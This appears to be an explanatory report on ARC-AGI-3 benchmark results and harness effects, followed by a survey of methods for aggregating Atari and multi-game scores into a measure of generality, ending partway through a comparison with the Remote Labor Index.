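Developers build competition programs specifically for the benchmark, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of general-purpose models. StochasticGoose earned its 12.58% on three private games from the preview version, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. The much lower scores at launch therefore do not mean that AI had got worse. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, also won the 2026 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle. Its score of 72.56% is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's with the standard harness, but its program played different games in its own harness.

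### What a model remembers between moves

Before each move, a reasoning model thinks privately and then writes a visible reply containing its action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what ARC Prize's harness did next, as of July:

1. It kept the reply, with any notes the model had written there, and discarded the private reasoning.
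2. It carried out the action and sent back the new board, along with the record of earlier boards, actions and notes.
3. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest part.

A board has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters hold at most 42 boards. If a model playing ls20, the game with the changing symbol, works out privately which object changes the symbol but replies with only "ACTION1", it has to work this out again from the boards on its next move. Some 40 moves later, the board on which the symbol changed no longer fits within the 175,000 characters either.

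Many models did reply this way. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the original instructions had only hinted that a reply would be carried forward, and that GPT and Gemini models, unlike others, tended to return only an action. ARC Prize made the instructions explicit in June but did not retest the six models it had already tested, which would have cost about $40,000. The earlier GPT and Gemini scores may therefore be too low, although no model did well with the new instructions until July.

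The provider adapter keeps the model's private reasoning in a form ARC Prize cannot read and passes it back to the model on the next move. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces the older material with a summary instead of deleting it. In ls20, the model would still have its conclusion about the symbol, and a good summary would preserve that conclusion after compaction removed the original boards.

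OpenAI tested these two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, using the 25 public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every move. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI published only the combined result, so the experiment doesn't show how much each setting contributed. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

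### Astra's scores with and without its reasoning

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The table shows the results on the semi-private games, taken from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
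| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the provider adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. The scores in that column differ by less than two games' worth of points, with each of the 55 games worth 1.8 points. With the standard harness, more effort usually helped a lot, presumably because a model that reasons longer before each move can reconstruct more of what it has lost.

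The exception is that Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. The standard harness discards private reasoning but keeps visible replies, so Astra may have done better with no reasoning effort because it reasoned in its replies instead.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. OpenAI estimated that Sol would have scored around 30% with the newer settings, which retain reasoning, according to a note quoted by the Hacker News commenter intenex. With both models on the standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points; with both on the newer settings, it leads by about 70. Changing the harness adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. These gains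 are large but smaller than Astra's lead, so Constantin's title gives the harness too much credit.

### Is a common harness fair?

ARC Prize uses a minimal harness mainly because a harness can contain its author's knowledge of the games. The Decoder describes a test at launch in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had prepared a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize has an entry on its community leaderboard with "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". According to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, this entry scored 95.3% in April, when the best models alone were still below 1%. If every model gets the same simple interface, no developer can prepare for the games in this way.

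But the same interface can affect models unequally. GPT-6.2 Astra gains about 30 points from the provider adapter and Gemini 4 Argon gains about 48, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 2.5. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in its products, so a test that removes the reasoning is a poor measure of how they perform in use. There was also a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* covers the dispute, but its headline compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2%, apparently on the harder semi-private games.

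Chollet responded by distinguishing two kinds of harness. He rules out any built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a provider's customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, even though this creates "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It still believes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do, should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

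The provider adapter gives a fairer comparison with the human baseline, because the people who set that baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Under the standard harness, a model starts each move with only a short note from its previous self, so its score depends on note-taking as well as the ability to learn a game. Note-taking is a useful skill for an AI agent on a long task, but a model could learn games very well and still take poor notes.

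### How the models of early 2026 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used coding agents to compare 160 attempts with a written solution for each game, and a person then checked the findings. In the most common failure, the model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, for example, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one action turned the container and saw by its sixth that another applied the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.

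The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as a version of Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted actions testing ideas from that game. Although ls20 had no familiar pictures or symbols, a slight resemblance was enough for the model's knowledge of other games to mislead it and make it worse at learning the new one.

A model could even complete a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly thought that clicking moved its character to the place it had clicked. The first level could be completed despite this mistake, and the model finished it in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets to fill them, and it scored 2.04% on the game.

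According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 settled on one theory too early and acted on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 generated more theories, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 recognised the mirror effect but then suggested the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi.

The harness may explain part of GPT-5.5's behaviour, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move will keep reopening questions it has already settled. OpenAI attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to this loss. Opus 4.7's tendency to stick to a wrong theory is harder to explain this way.

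These interpretations of the models' reasoning are also less certain than the scores. ARC Prize reported in May that Opus 4.7 had understood the mirrored movement in ar25 by its fourth step, but in June it wrote that the same model had got through that level by trial and error in 136 actions, without ever stating the rule. The newer Opus 4.8 stated the rule by the fifth frame and finished in 24 actions. In the game dc22, Opus 4.8 completed three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, going through five theories that contradicted one another.

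### Algebraic notes

GPT-6 Astra's notes were much more precise. In s5i5, a game with rotating parts that extend and retract, it wrote `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` to record the level, the position of the hub and the length of each part. It named each part by its colour number. The note `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` was a three-step plan, and `rotate=(49,18)` recorded where to click to turn the hub.

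Notes like these suit the standard harness because they fit a working model of the game into a few dozen characters. They also avoid the error in cd82 because they give each control with its effect and its place in a plan. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but none as exact or as dense.

With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

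The comparison favours the model in one way, because it could think at length about each move, while the human testers' pay and time limits gave them a reason to hurry but no reason to save actions. Astra was also far more expensive, at $18,817 for its 99.9% run, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonuses.

### Programs that model the game

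Other systems reached high scores by letting a model write code while it played. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model build a program that simulates the game:

1. The model decides which parts of the board are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a function that takes a board and an action and predicts the next board.
3. It runs this function on every move made so far and corrects it wherever the prediction is wrong.
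4. It searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that completes the level, plays it, and revises the program if something unexpected happens.

This resembles the code world models of Lehrach and colleagues, except that the model gets no written rules and has to infer all of them. Aguilar Martín's models failed to do this from examples, but they could not choose their own experiments, as this model can.

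Zeng and colleagues reported 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran each game once. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. This makes the totals hard to compare with scores from a single attempt. If a system has an 80% chance of solving a game, at least one of two attempts will succeed 96% of the time.

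*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler harness. It writes every board, action and plan to a log file, and a coding agent searches the log with ordinary programming tools. The harness doesn't instruct the model to write a simulator, but some models did. In the game s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed the whole log through its own simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones and corrected a rule.

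The log raised the coding agents' scores on the public games by an average of 18 points. With the log, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% on these games in single attempts of at most 500 actions per game, compared with 0.43% on the semi-private games with the standard harness. The public games are easier, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about two to three times higher on them than on the semi-private games, so most of GPT-5.5's gain must have come from the coding tools and the log. Claude Fable 5 reached 97.4% with a larger action budget and the better of two attempts.

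Fox and colleagues also tried adding note-taking tools, which helped little, and better tools for searching the log, which helped steadily. When taking notes, the model has to guess which details will matter later, but a complete log lets it look them up when it needs them. The gains were clearest in games where the current board doesn't reveal how the game works.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in this harness too. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against the real game. ARC Prize treats such results as the performance of the model and its tools together, since the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. NVIDIA makes a similar point about its own agent system, AVO, which took Claude Opus 5 from about 30% to 100%.

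### Small models in the Kaggle contest

Programs in the Kaggle contest have no internet access, so they cannot call the largest commercial models. ARC Prize reported that Tufa Labs was in first place on 30 June with a program called The Duck. The program ran Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model that could write and run Python within it. The model could view the board as a picture or as a grid of characters, or zoom in on one region. When the conversation became too long, the program dropped the oldest messages.

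The second and third programs used another small model, Gemma-4-31B, which took images of the board as input, kept a short memory of its reflections and returned its next actions without writing code. The third could also generate several candidate actions and choose among them, but its best run had this feature turned off. Tufa Labs also found that its hand-designed tools made its model play worse, and credited its progress to better base models and to using images as well as text. Hand-designed additions often hurt performance in these contests, whereas programs with a good hand-designed search usually won the older competitions.

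The developer of the third program also found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones, which is a reason for caution about Schema's and PRO-LONG's scores on the public set. By December, Tufa Labs had reached its winning score on hidden games, and the contest's $700,000 grand prize remained unclaimed.

### What saturation does not prove

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. With the provider adapter, ARC-AGI-3 reached this point in September, less than six months after its release. With the standard harness, the leading models' scores still differ, but partly because some models take better notes than others.

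ARC Prize warned at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated this when Astra scored 99.9%. It regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, because Astra worked out cause and effect in unfamiliar games and reached goals that nobody had stated. But the games are small and deterministic, and each has a fixed goal that its designer chose. ARC Prize says they do not represent the real world's complexity and open-endedness.

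In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), an AI researcher and longtime critic of claims about language models, called Astra's symbolic models of the games a real advance and a vindication of his own views. He said the main unknown was how robust this ability is. He expected many problems in open-ended tasks and better results where a computer can check the answer. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle how robust the ability is, because all its games signal when a level is complete.

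ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the benchmark will test what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

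## Turning results on many games into one measure of generality

A score of 60% on ARC-AGI-3 could come from an agent that plays every game fairly well, or from one that plays 60% of the games perfectly and fails at the rest. The two agents get the same score, although the first succeeds on a much broader range of games. Every benchmark with many games has this problem. Researchers have worked on it longest with games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977.

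### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play Atari games through an emulator. At each step the program receives the screen image and chooses one of 18 joystick actions, and its reward is the change in the game's score. As in GVGAI's learning track, the program is not given the rules. The researchers wanted games that were varied and interesting to people. They also wanted games made by someone else, because researchers who design their own tests may favour their own methods. Commercial developers had written more than 500 games for the Atari console.

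"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" describes learning programs that were tuned on five games and then tested on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 suitable ones. The test exposed at least one weak method. DISCO, which tries to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the new ones. However, every program learned each test game from scratch, over 5,000 practice episodes, so the held-out games tested the design of a learning method and not the skill of an already trained player.

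Raw Atari scores cannot be averaged, because a good human score is about 12 in Boxing and about 70,000 in Private Eye. Researchers usually convert them to a human-normalised score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Each game's scores are rescaled so that random play gets 0% and the human baseline gets 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores for random play and a professional human player. In Breakout these are 1.7 and 30.5, so an agent that averages 16.1 points gets 50%.

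The same percentage can mean different things in different games. In Boxing, the maximum of 100 points gives 833%. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so no agent can exceed 108%. In Beam Rider, DeepMind's MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, reached 27,469%. A few games where very high percentages are possible can therefore determine the average.

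### How averages mislead

Suppose an agent gets 2,000% of the human score on one game and 5% on each of four others. Its mean is 404%, which suggests that it plays about four times as well as a human, but its median is 5%. The median describes this agent better, since it plays four of the five games very badly.

Real results can be almost as uneven. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives scores for an agent called JAT. On the first 12 Atari games in alphabetical order, JAT's scores range from 0% in Bowling to 772% in Boxing. The mean is 124% and the median is 20%, and JAT beats the human baseline in four of the games.

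Bellemare and colleagues had already run into the problem in their first experiments. They normalised scores against very simple players, such as one that always presses the same button. The best of these players scored 2 points in Zaxxon, while a learning method called LSH scored 3,365, nearly 1,700 times as much. This one game made LSH look far better on average than its rivals. Yet another method, BASS, did significantly better than LSH in 36 games and significantly worse in only 17.

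The median can also mislead, because it ignores how bad the worst results are. In a DeepMind blog post, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) imagine a benchmark of 20 tasks. One agent scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on eight, so its mean is 240% and its median is 200%. Another scores 150% on everything. The first agent has the higher mean and median, although it fails at eight tasks. Puigdomènech and colleagues recommend looking at the 5th percentile, which is close to an agent's worst result.

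Another remedy is to cap each game's score at 100% before averaging, so that a very high score in one game cannot make up for failure in another. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compared several learning programs on 57 Atari games in all these ways.

| Measure | Agent57 | R2D2 (bandit) | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 2,382% |
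| Capped mean | 100% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile | 116.7% | 93.3% | 0.03% |
| Games above human baseline | 57 | 54 | 51 |

MuZero has the best mean and median of the three but the worst result on every other measure. In Venture, for example, it did no better than random play.

### Why Agent57's result was not transfer

Agent57 was the first learning program to beat the human baseline in all 57 games. It learns 32 ways of playing, some that explore widely and others that go straight for points, and a controller chooses among them during training. It passed the baseline in 51 games within 5 billion frames. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed.

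Agent57 trained afresh on each game, so the results come from 57 separate players, and nothing learned in Pong helped in Skiing. The players share only the learning algorithm and its settings, so the generality is in the learning method, as with AlphaZero, and not in any one trained player. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues designed the controller to allow "specialization to the particular game it is learning". They also did not hold out any of the 57 games for testing. They concentrated on ten games that earlier programs had failed at, and made changes with the known difficulties of Skiing and Solaris in mind.

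Other Atari agents often fail on slightly altered versions of games they have mastered. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed games by overwriting parts of the console's memory. Most of the changes made the games easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars are stopped. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball, so a motionless opponent misled them.

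Blüml and colleagues did not test Agent57, but every algorithm they did test did worse on the altered games. IMPALA, which held up better than the other deep-learning agents, still lost more than half its score in ten of 15 games. People who had practised the originals for 10 to 15 minutes improved in 13 of the 15. The researchers picked these 15 versions partly because most agents did badly on them, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap.

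### Atari results since Agent57

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes MEME, a successor to Agent57 that needed about a two-hundredth of the experience to pass the human baseline. In Alien, MEME reached 592% after 200 million frames, while Agent57 was at 42% after a billion.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) concentrates on the ten hard games that Agent57's developers singled out. Its agent, Wayfarer, discovers reusable skills, such as crossing a room, without needing points from the game to guide it. Wayfarer uses the same settings for all ten games and has the best results on them among agents that learn from a single stream of play. Skills discovered in one part of a game transfer to parts the agent has not seen, but Wayfarer still learns each game separately.

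DeepMind's DiscoRL transfers a learning rule between games, not a trained player, so the agents it trains still start as beginners. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) let a population of agents play the 57 Atari games and used their progress to improve the rule by which they learned. The resulting rule, Disco57, then trained new agents in environments that had not been used to discover it. Disco103, a version discovered on a wider range of environments, was stronger. DiscoRL in effect automates the work of people like Agent57's designers.

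According to notes on *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57 has an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, or 1,386% of the human baseline. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and uses more of the data than the median. But it has a serious defect as a measure of generality, because an agent could score zero in 14 of the 57 games without those zeros entering the average.

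### Universal intelligence

All these measures depend on which games someone happened to choose. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove that choice in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by including every environment that a computer could run. They describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and define it for an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$$

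Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments, $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that fully describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Ordinary and reversed tic-tac-toe have programs of nearly the same length, so they would count about equally. A game whose program is 100 bits longer than theirs would count about $10^{30}$ times less.

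Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. But Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, suggest that this one may favour the simplest tasks too heavily. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't follow that success at simple tasks matters more than success at complicated ones.

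Nobody can calculate the measure exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for a game requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that one can approach the true value but never finish calculating it. The definition also ignores thinking time, so an agent that needs a billion years per move can score as well as one that needs a second.

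Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed a practical version. They restricted the environments to games written in a game description language, and replaced Kolmogorov complexity with

$$K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu)$$

where $l$ is the length of the game's description, which need not be the shortest, and $\tau$ is the time it takes to run. A tester draws games at random, with probability proportional to $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and takes the plain average of the agent's results. The average needs no further weighting, because simple games already come up more often. The tester can stop at any point, and the estimate gets better with every game.

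Schaul and colleagues also gave the agent a fixed amount of time per game to divide between practice and a scored phase. The agent decides when to switch and cannot go back. A program that learns by trial and error can make its early mistakes during practice, while one that reasons from the start can skip practice. They decided against scoring improvement from early to late attempts, because an agent could then raise its score by deliberately playing badly at first.

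The choice of language brings back some of the arbitrariness that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. VGDL, for example, suits dungeon games but not Tetris, so a test that sampled short VGDL games would mostly measure skill at moving around a grid and touching objects. The rewards also need a common scale, or a game that awards thousands of points will dominate this average as Zaxxon dominated the early Atari results.

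### Duplicate games and Nash averaging

Even when scores share a common scale, their mean depends on how many games of each kind the set contains. In this invented example, a designer adds two more shooting games that differ from the first only in their artwork.

| Agent | Maze | Shooter | Mean of the two games | Mean with three shooters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Q | 40 | 70 | 55 | 62.5 |

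Adding the copies puts Q ahead of P, although neither agent has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that people currently have to spot such duplicates themselves, which is difficult when two games look different but test the same skill.

Their solution, Nash averaging, treats the results as a game between two imaginary players. One chooses a mixture $p$ of agents to get a high score, and the other chooses a mixture $q$ of tasks to keep the score low. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of agent $i$ on task $j$, they play

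$$\max_p \min_q \sum_{i,j} p_i\, S_{ij}\, q_j$$

Each agent's rating is its average score under the task player's best mixture. If several mixtures are equally good, the method uses the most even one. In the example, the task player gives the maze a weight of 4/9 and the shooter 5/9, and both agents get 56.7. With three shooters, they split the 5/9 and the ratings stay the same.

P and Q tie because each is better at something. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the human baseline on Atari tied with the best agents in the same way, even though some agents had far higher averages. They took this as a sign that AI had not yet surpassed human performance. Agent57 would break the tie because it scores above 100% in every game, so its average stays above 100% however the games are weighted.

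Nash averaging solves the problem of duplicate games but makes the rating sensitive to a few peculiar ones. Balduzzi and colleagues are therefore not quite right that including every available task does no harm apart from the extra computing. Suppose a test includes a broken game in which every agent scores zero, and no agent scores below zero in any game. If one agent does well in all the other games, the task player will put all its weight on the broken one, and all the agents will tie at zero. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls the general problem "adversarial task selection", because the method can ignore most tasks and concentrate on those where agents do worst.

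### Item response theory: separating ability from generality

Educational testers have long had to compare people who answer questions of different difficulty. Item response theory, their standard tool, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people from the same table of results. In a common version, the probability that agent $i$ succeeds at game $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

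where $\theta_i$ is the agent's ability, $b_j$ is the game's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the game separates strong agents from weak ones. If an agent's ability is one unit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time when $a = 1$ and 95% of the time when $a = 3$.

Testers can use the model to identify games that are poor tests. In Bellemare and colleagues' first experiments, the best policy in Tennis was to do nothing, because an agent that never serves never loses a point. A game in which weak agents outscore strong ones gets a negative discrimination, a sign that it may not measure skill.

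Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo applied item response theory to results from Atari and GVGAI, and added a separate indicator of generality. They call an agent general if it consistently succeeds at easy problems and fails only at hard ones. If two agents each win five of ten games, but one wins the five easiest and the other wins a mix of easy and hard ones, the first has the higher generality.

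This is closer to predictability than to breadth, since both agents succeed at the same number of games. A tester who knows the difficulty of a new game can make a good guess at whether an agent with high generality will win it. The weakness is that difficulty depends on who took the test. For years, learning programs failed at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration before the first points. An agent that won it but failed at some shooting games would look erratic if difficulty were based on those programs' results, but might look quite regular if it were based on people's.

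### When results form a cycle

In games between agents, a ranking can fail for another reason. Chess and Go players usually get Elo ratings, which predict that a player rated $r_i$ beats one rated $r_j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

Elo ratings assume that skill can be measured on a single scale. Balduzzi and colleagues give a counterexample from Go. One version of AlphaGo (A) beat another (B) 70% of the time, B beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat A 60% of the time. In this cycle, Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. They can also mislead when there is no cycle among the strongest players, because adding many copies of an opponent that an agent beats raises the agent's rating.

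AlphaRank deals with cycles by modeling a population that uses one program at a time. Now and then someone tries another, and the population tends to switch if the new program wins. A program's rating is the share of time the population uses it in the long run. If the winner always takes over, the three Go programs each get a third, and a fourth program that loses to all of them gets zero.

Soft Condorcet Optimization treats each game as a voter that ranks the agents. It searches for ratings that contradict as few of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible, using a smooth count of contradictions to make the search efficient. Only the order of agents within each game matters, so a score of 27,469% counts no more than a narrow win. Li and colleagues used both methods to compare search algorithms.

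### One table, many rankings

The choice of method for combining results can matter more than the results themselves. The human-normalised scores below are invented and cover three agents. Agent A is the one from the earlier example, with a mean of 404%.

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 110% | 110% | 110% | 110% | 110% |
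| C | 300% | 300% | 300% | 0% | 0% |

| Method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Mean | A (404%), C (180%), B (110%) |
| Median | C (300%), B (110%), A (5%) |
| Capped mean | B (100%), C (60%), A (24%) |
| Worst game | B (110%), A (5%), C (0%) |
| Ability in item response theory, with 100% as success | B, C, A |
| Nash averaging | All tie at 110% |
| AlphaRank on games won, where the winner always takes over | All tie at one third |
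| Soft Condorcet | B, A, C or C, B, A |

Each agent comes first under at least one method. The last two rows reflect a cycle in which B beats A in four of the five games, A beats C in three, and C beats B in three. The two Soft Condorcet orders each contradict six of the 15 pairwise preferences, and the only ranking they share is B above A.

AI GameStore's geometric mean gives yet another result. If zeros count as 1%, B scores 110%, C 31% and A 17%. If zeros count as 0.1%, C falls to 12%, behind A.

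If generality means breadth, B is the natural choice, since it is the only agent that can play all five games. But its rank by number of games above human level depends on the human baseline. If the testers had found a slightly better player, whose lead over random play was 20% larger, B would score 92% on every game. It would then be above human level in no games, compared with three for C and one for A, and would fall from first place to last. Its capped mean would fall only from 100% to 92%, still well ahead of C's 60%. A capped mean is therefore a safer summary of breadth than a count of games won, though readers still need the individual scores to see where an agent fails.

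## What success at unfamiliar games says about other abilities

A capped mean and similar summaries describe how broadly a system plays games, but most people who quote game scores want to know about its other abilities. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020), a survey of game AI, expresses the common hope that a method that quickly learns any game will eventually learn other tasks quickly too, such as handling objects with a robot. By late 2026, a few models had results on both unfamiliar games and paid work.

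### Why game scores might or might not carry over

ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to test four abilities: exploring to get information, building a model that predicts what will happen, choosing goals when rewards are rare, and planning a route to the goal while correcting mistakes. People need all four outside games. An engineer who inherits an undocumented billing system has to experiment with it, work out how it responds, decide what a repaired version should do, and plan the repair.

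Games can also test whether a system can combine its abilities. In AI GameStore, Ying and colleagues found that models came close to the median human mainly in games that relied heavily on only one ability, and that scores dropped sharply as games relied on more of them. Separate tests of memory, vision and planning could miss this weakness, which matters because most jobs need several abilities at once.

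The main argument against inferring other abilities from success at unfamiliar games is that games are unusually tidy. The ones in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, have fixed goals and signal when a level is complete. By contrast, a faulty repair to a billing system might look fine until the end of the month. An agent that produces a good result half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, but this only helps if it can tell which attempts worked. Otherwise, the result it submits still has a 50% chance of being good.

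People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a puzzle test helps predict how a person will do at school or work. Machines need not follow this pattern. Deep Blue, a chess computer, could not play checkers.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) proposed the more specific rule that AI could reliably automate a task if the training data covered the necessary knowledge and the task gave feedback that a system could verify. A task can meet one condition without the other, as the examples below show.

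| | Success is easy to check | Success is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data covers the task well | Proving theorems, programming | Designing an advertisement |
| Training data covers the task poorly | ARC-AGI-3 | Running a new kind of business |

### A mathematical proof and a score of 7.8%

GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, states that if no single link holds two parts of a network together, the network has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice.

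The contrast is less extreme than it looks. The standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced older material with summaries, Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled. The comparison also sets a single success against an average over 55 games, and a model may solve one famous problem after failing at many others.

Even with the better settings, Sol scored 38.3% on those easier games, below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester. The model had proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but it was still worse than ordinary people at small puzzle games. This fits Chollet and colleagues' rule, since training data covers mathematics far better than it covers games that nobody has seen.

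GPT-6 Astra, which completed nearly all the hidden games two months later, fits the rule less well. Either good coverage had become less important, or Astra had gained it from training on similar puzzles. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to show which explanation is right.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, in fields including architecture, product design and video animation. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. People compare the agent's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

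The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, thus succeeded on only about one freelance project in five.

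The two percentages have different baselines, however. ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with untrained members of the public, while the index compares it with a professional in each field. Most people who can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game could not draw up architectural plans, and very few could match the professionals on a fifth of the 240 projects. So the gap between 99.9% and 21% does not mean that Astra is better than most people at games but worse at work.

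A better check is whether models with higher game scores also do better on the index. Four models have published results on both the index and the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 6.3% |
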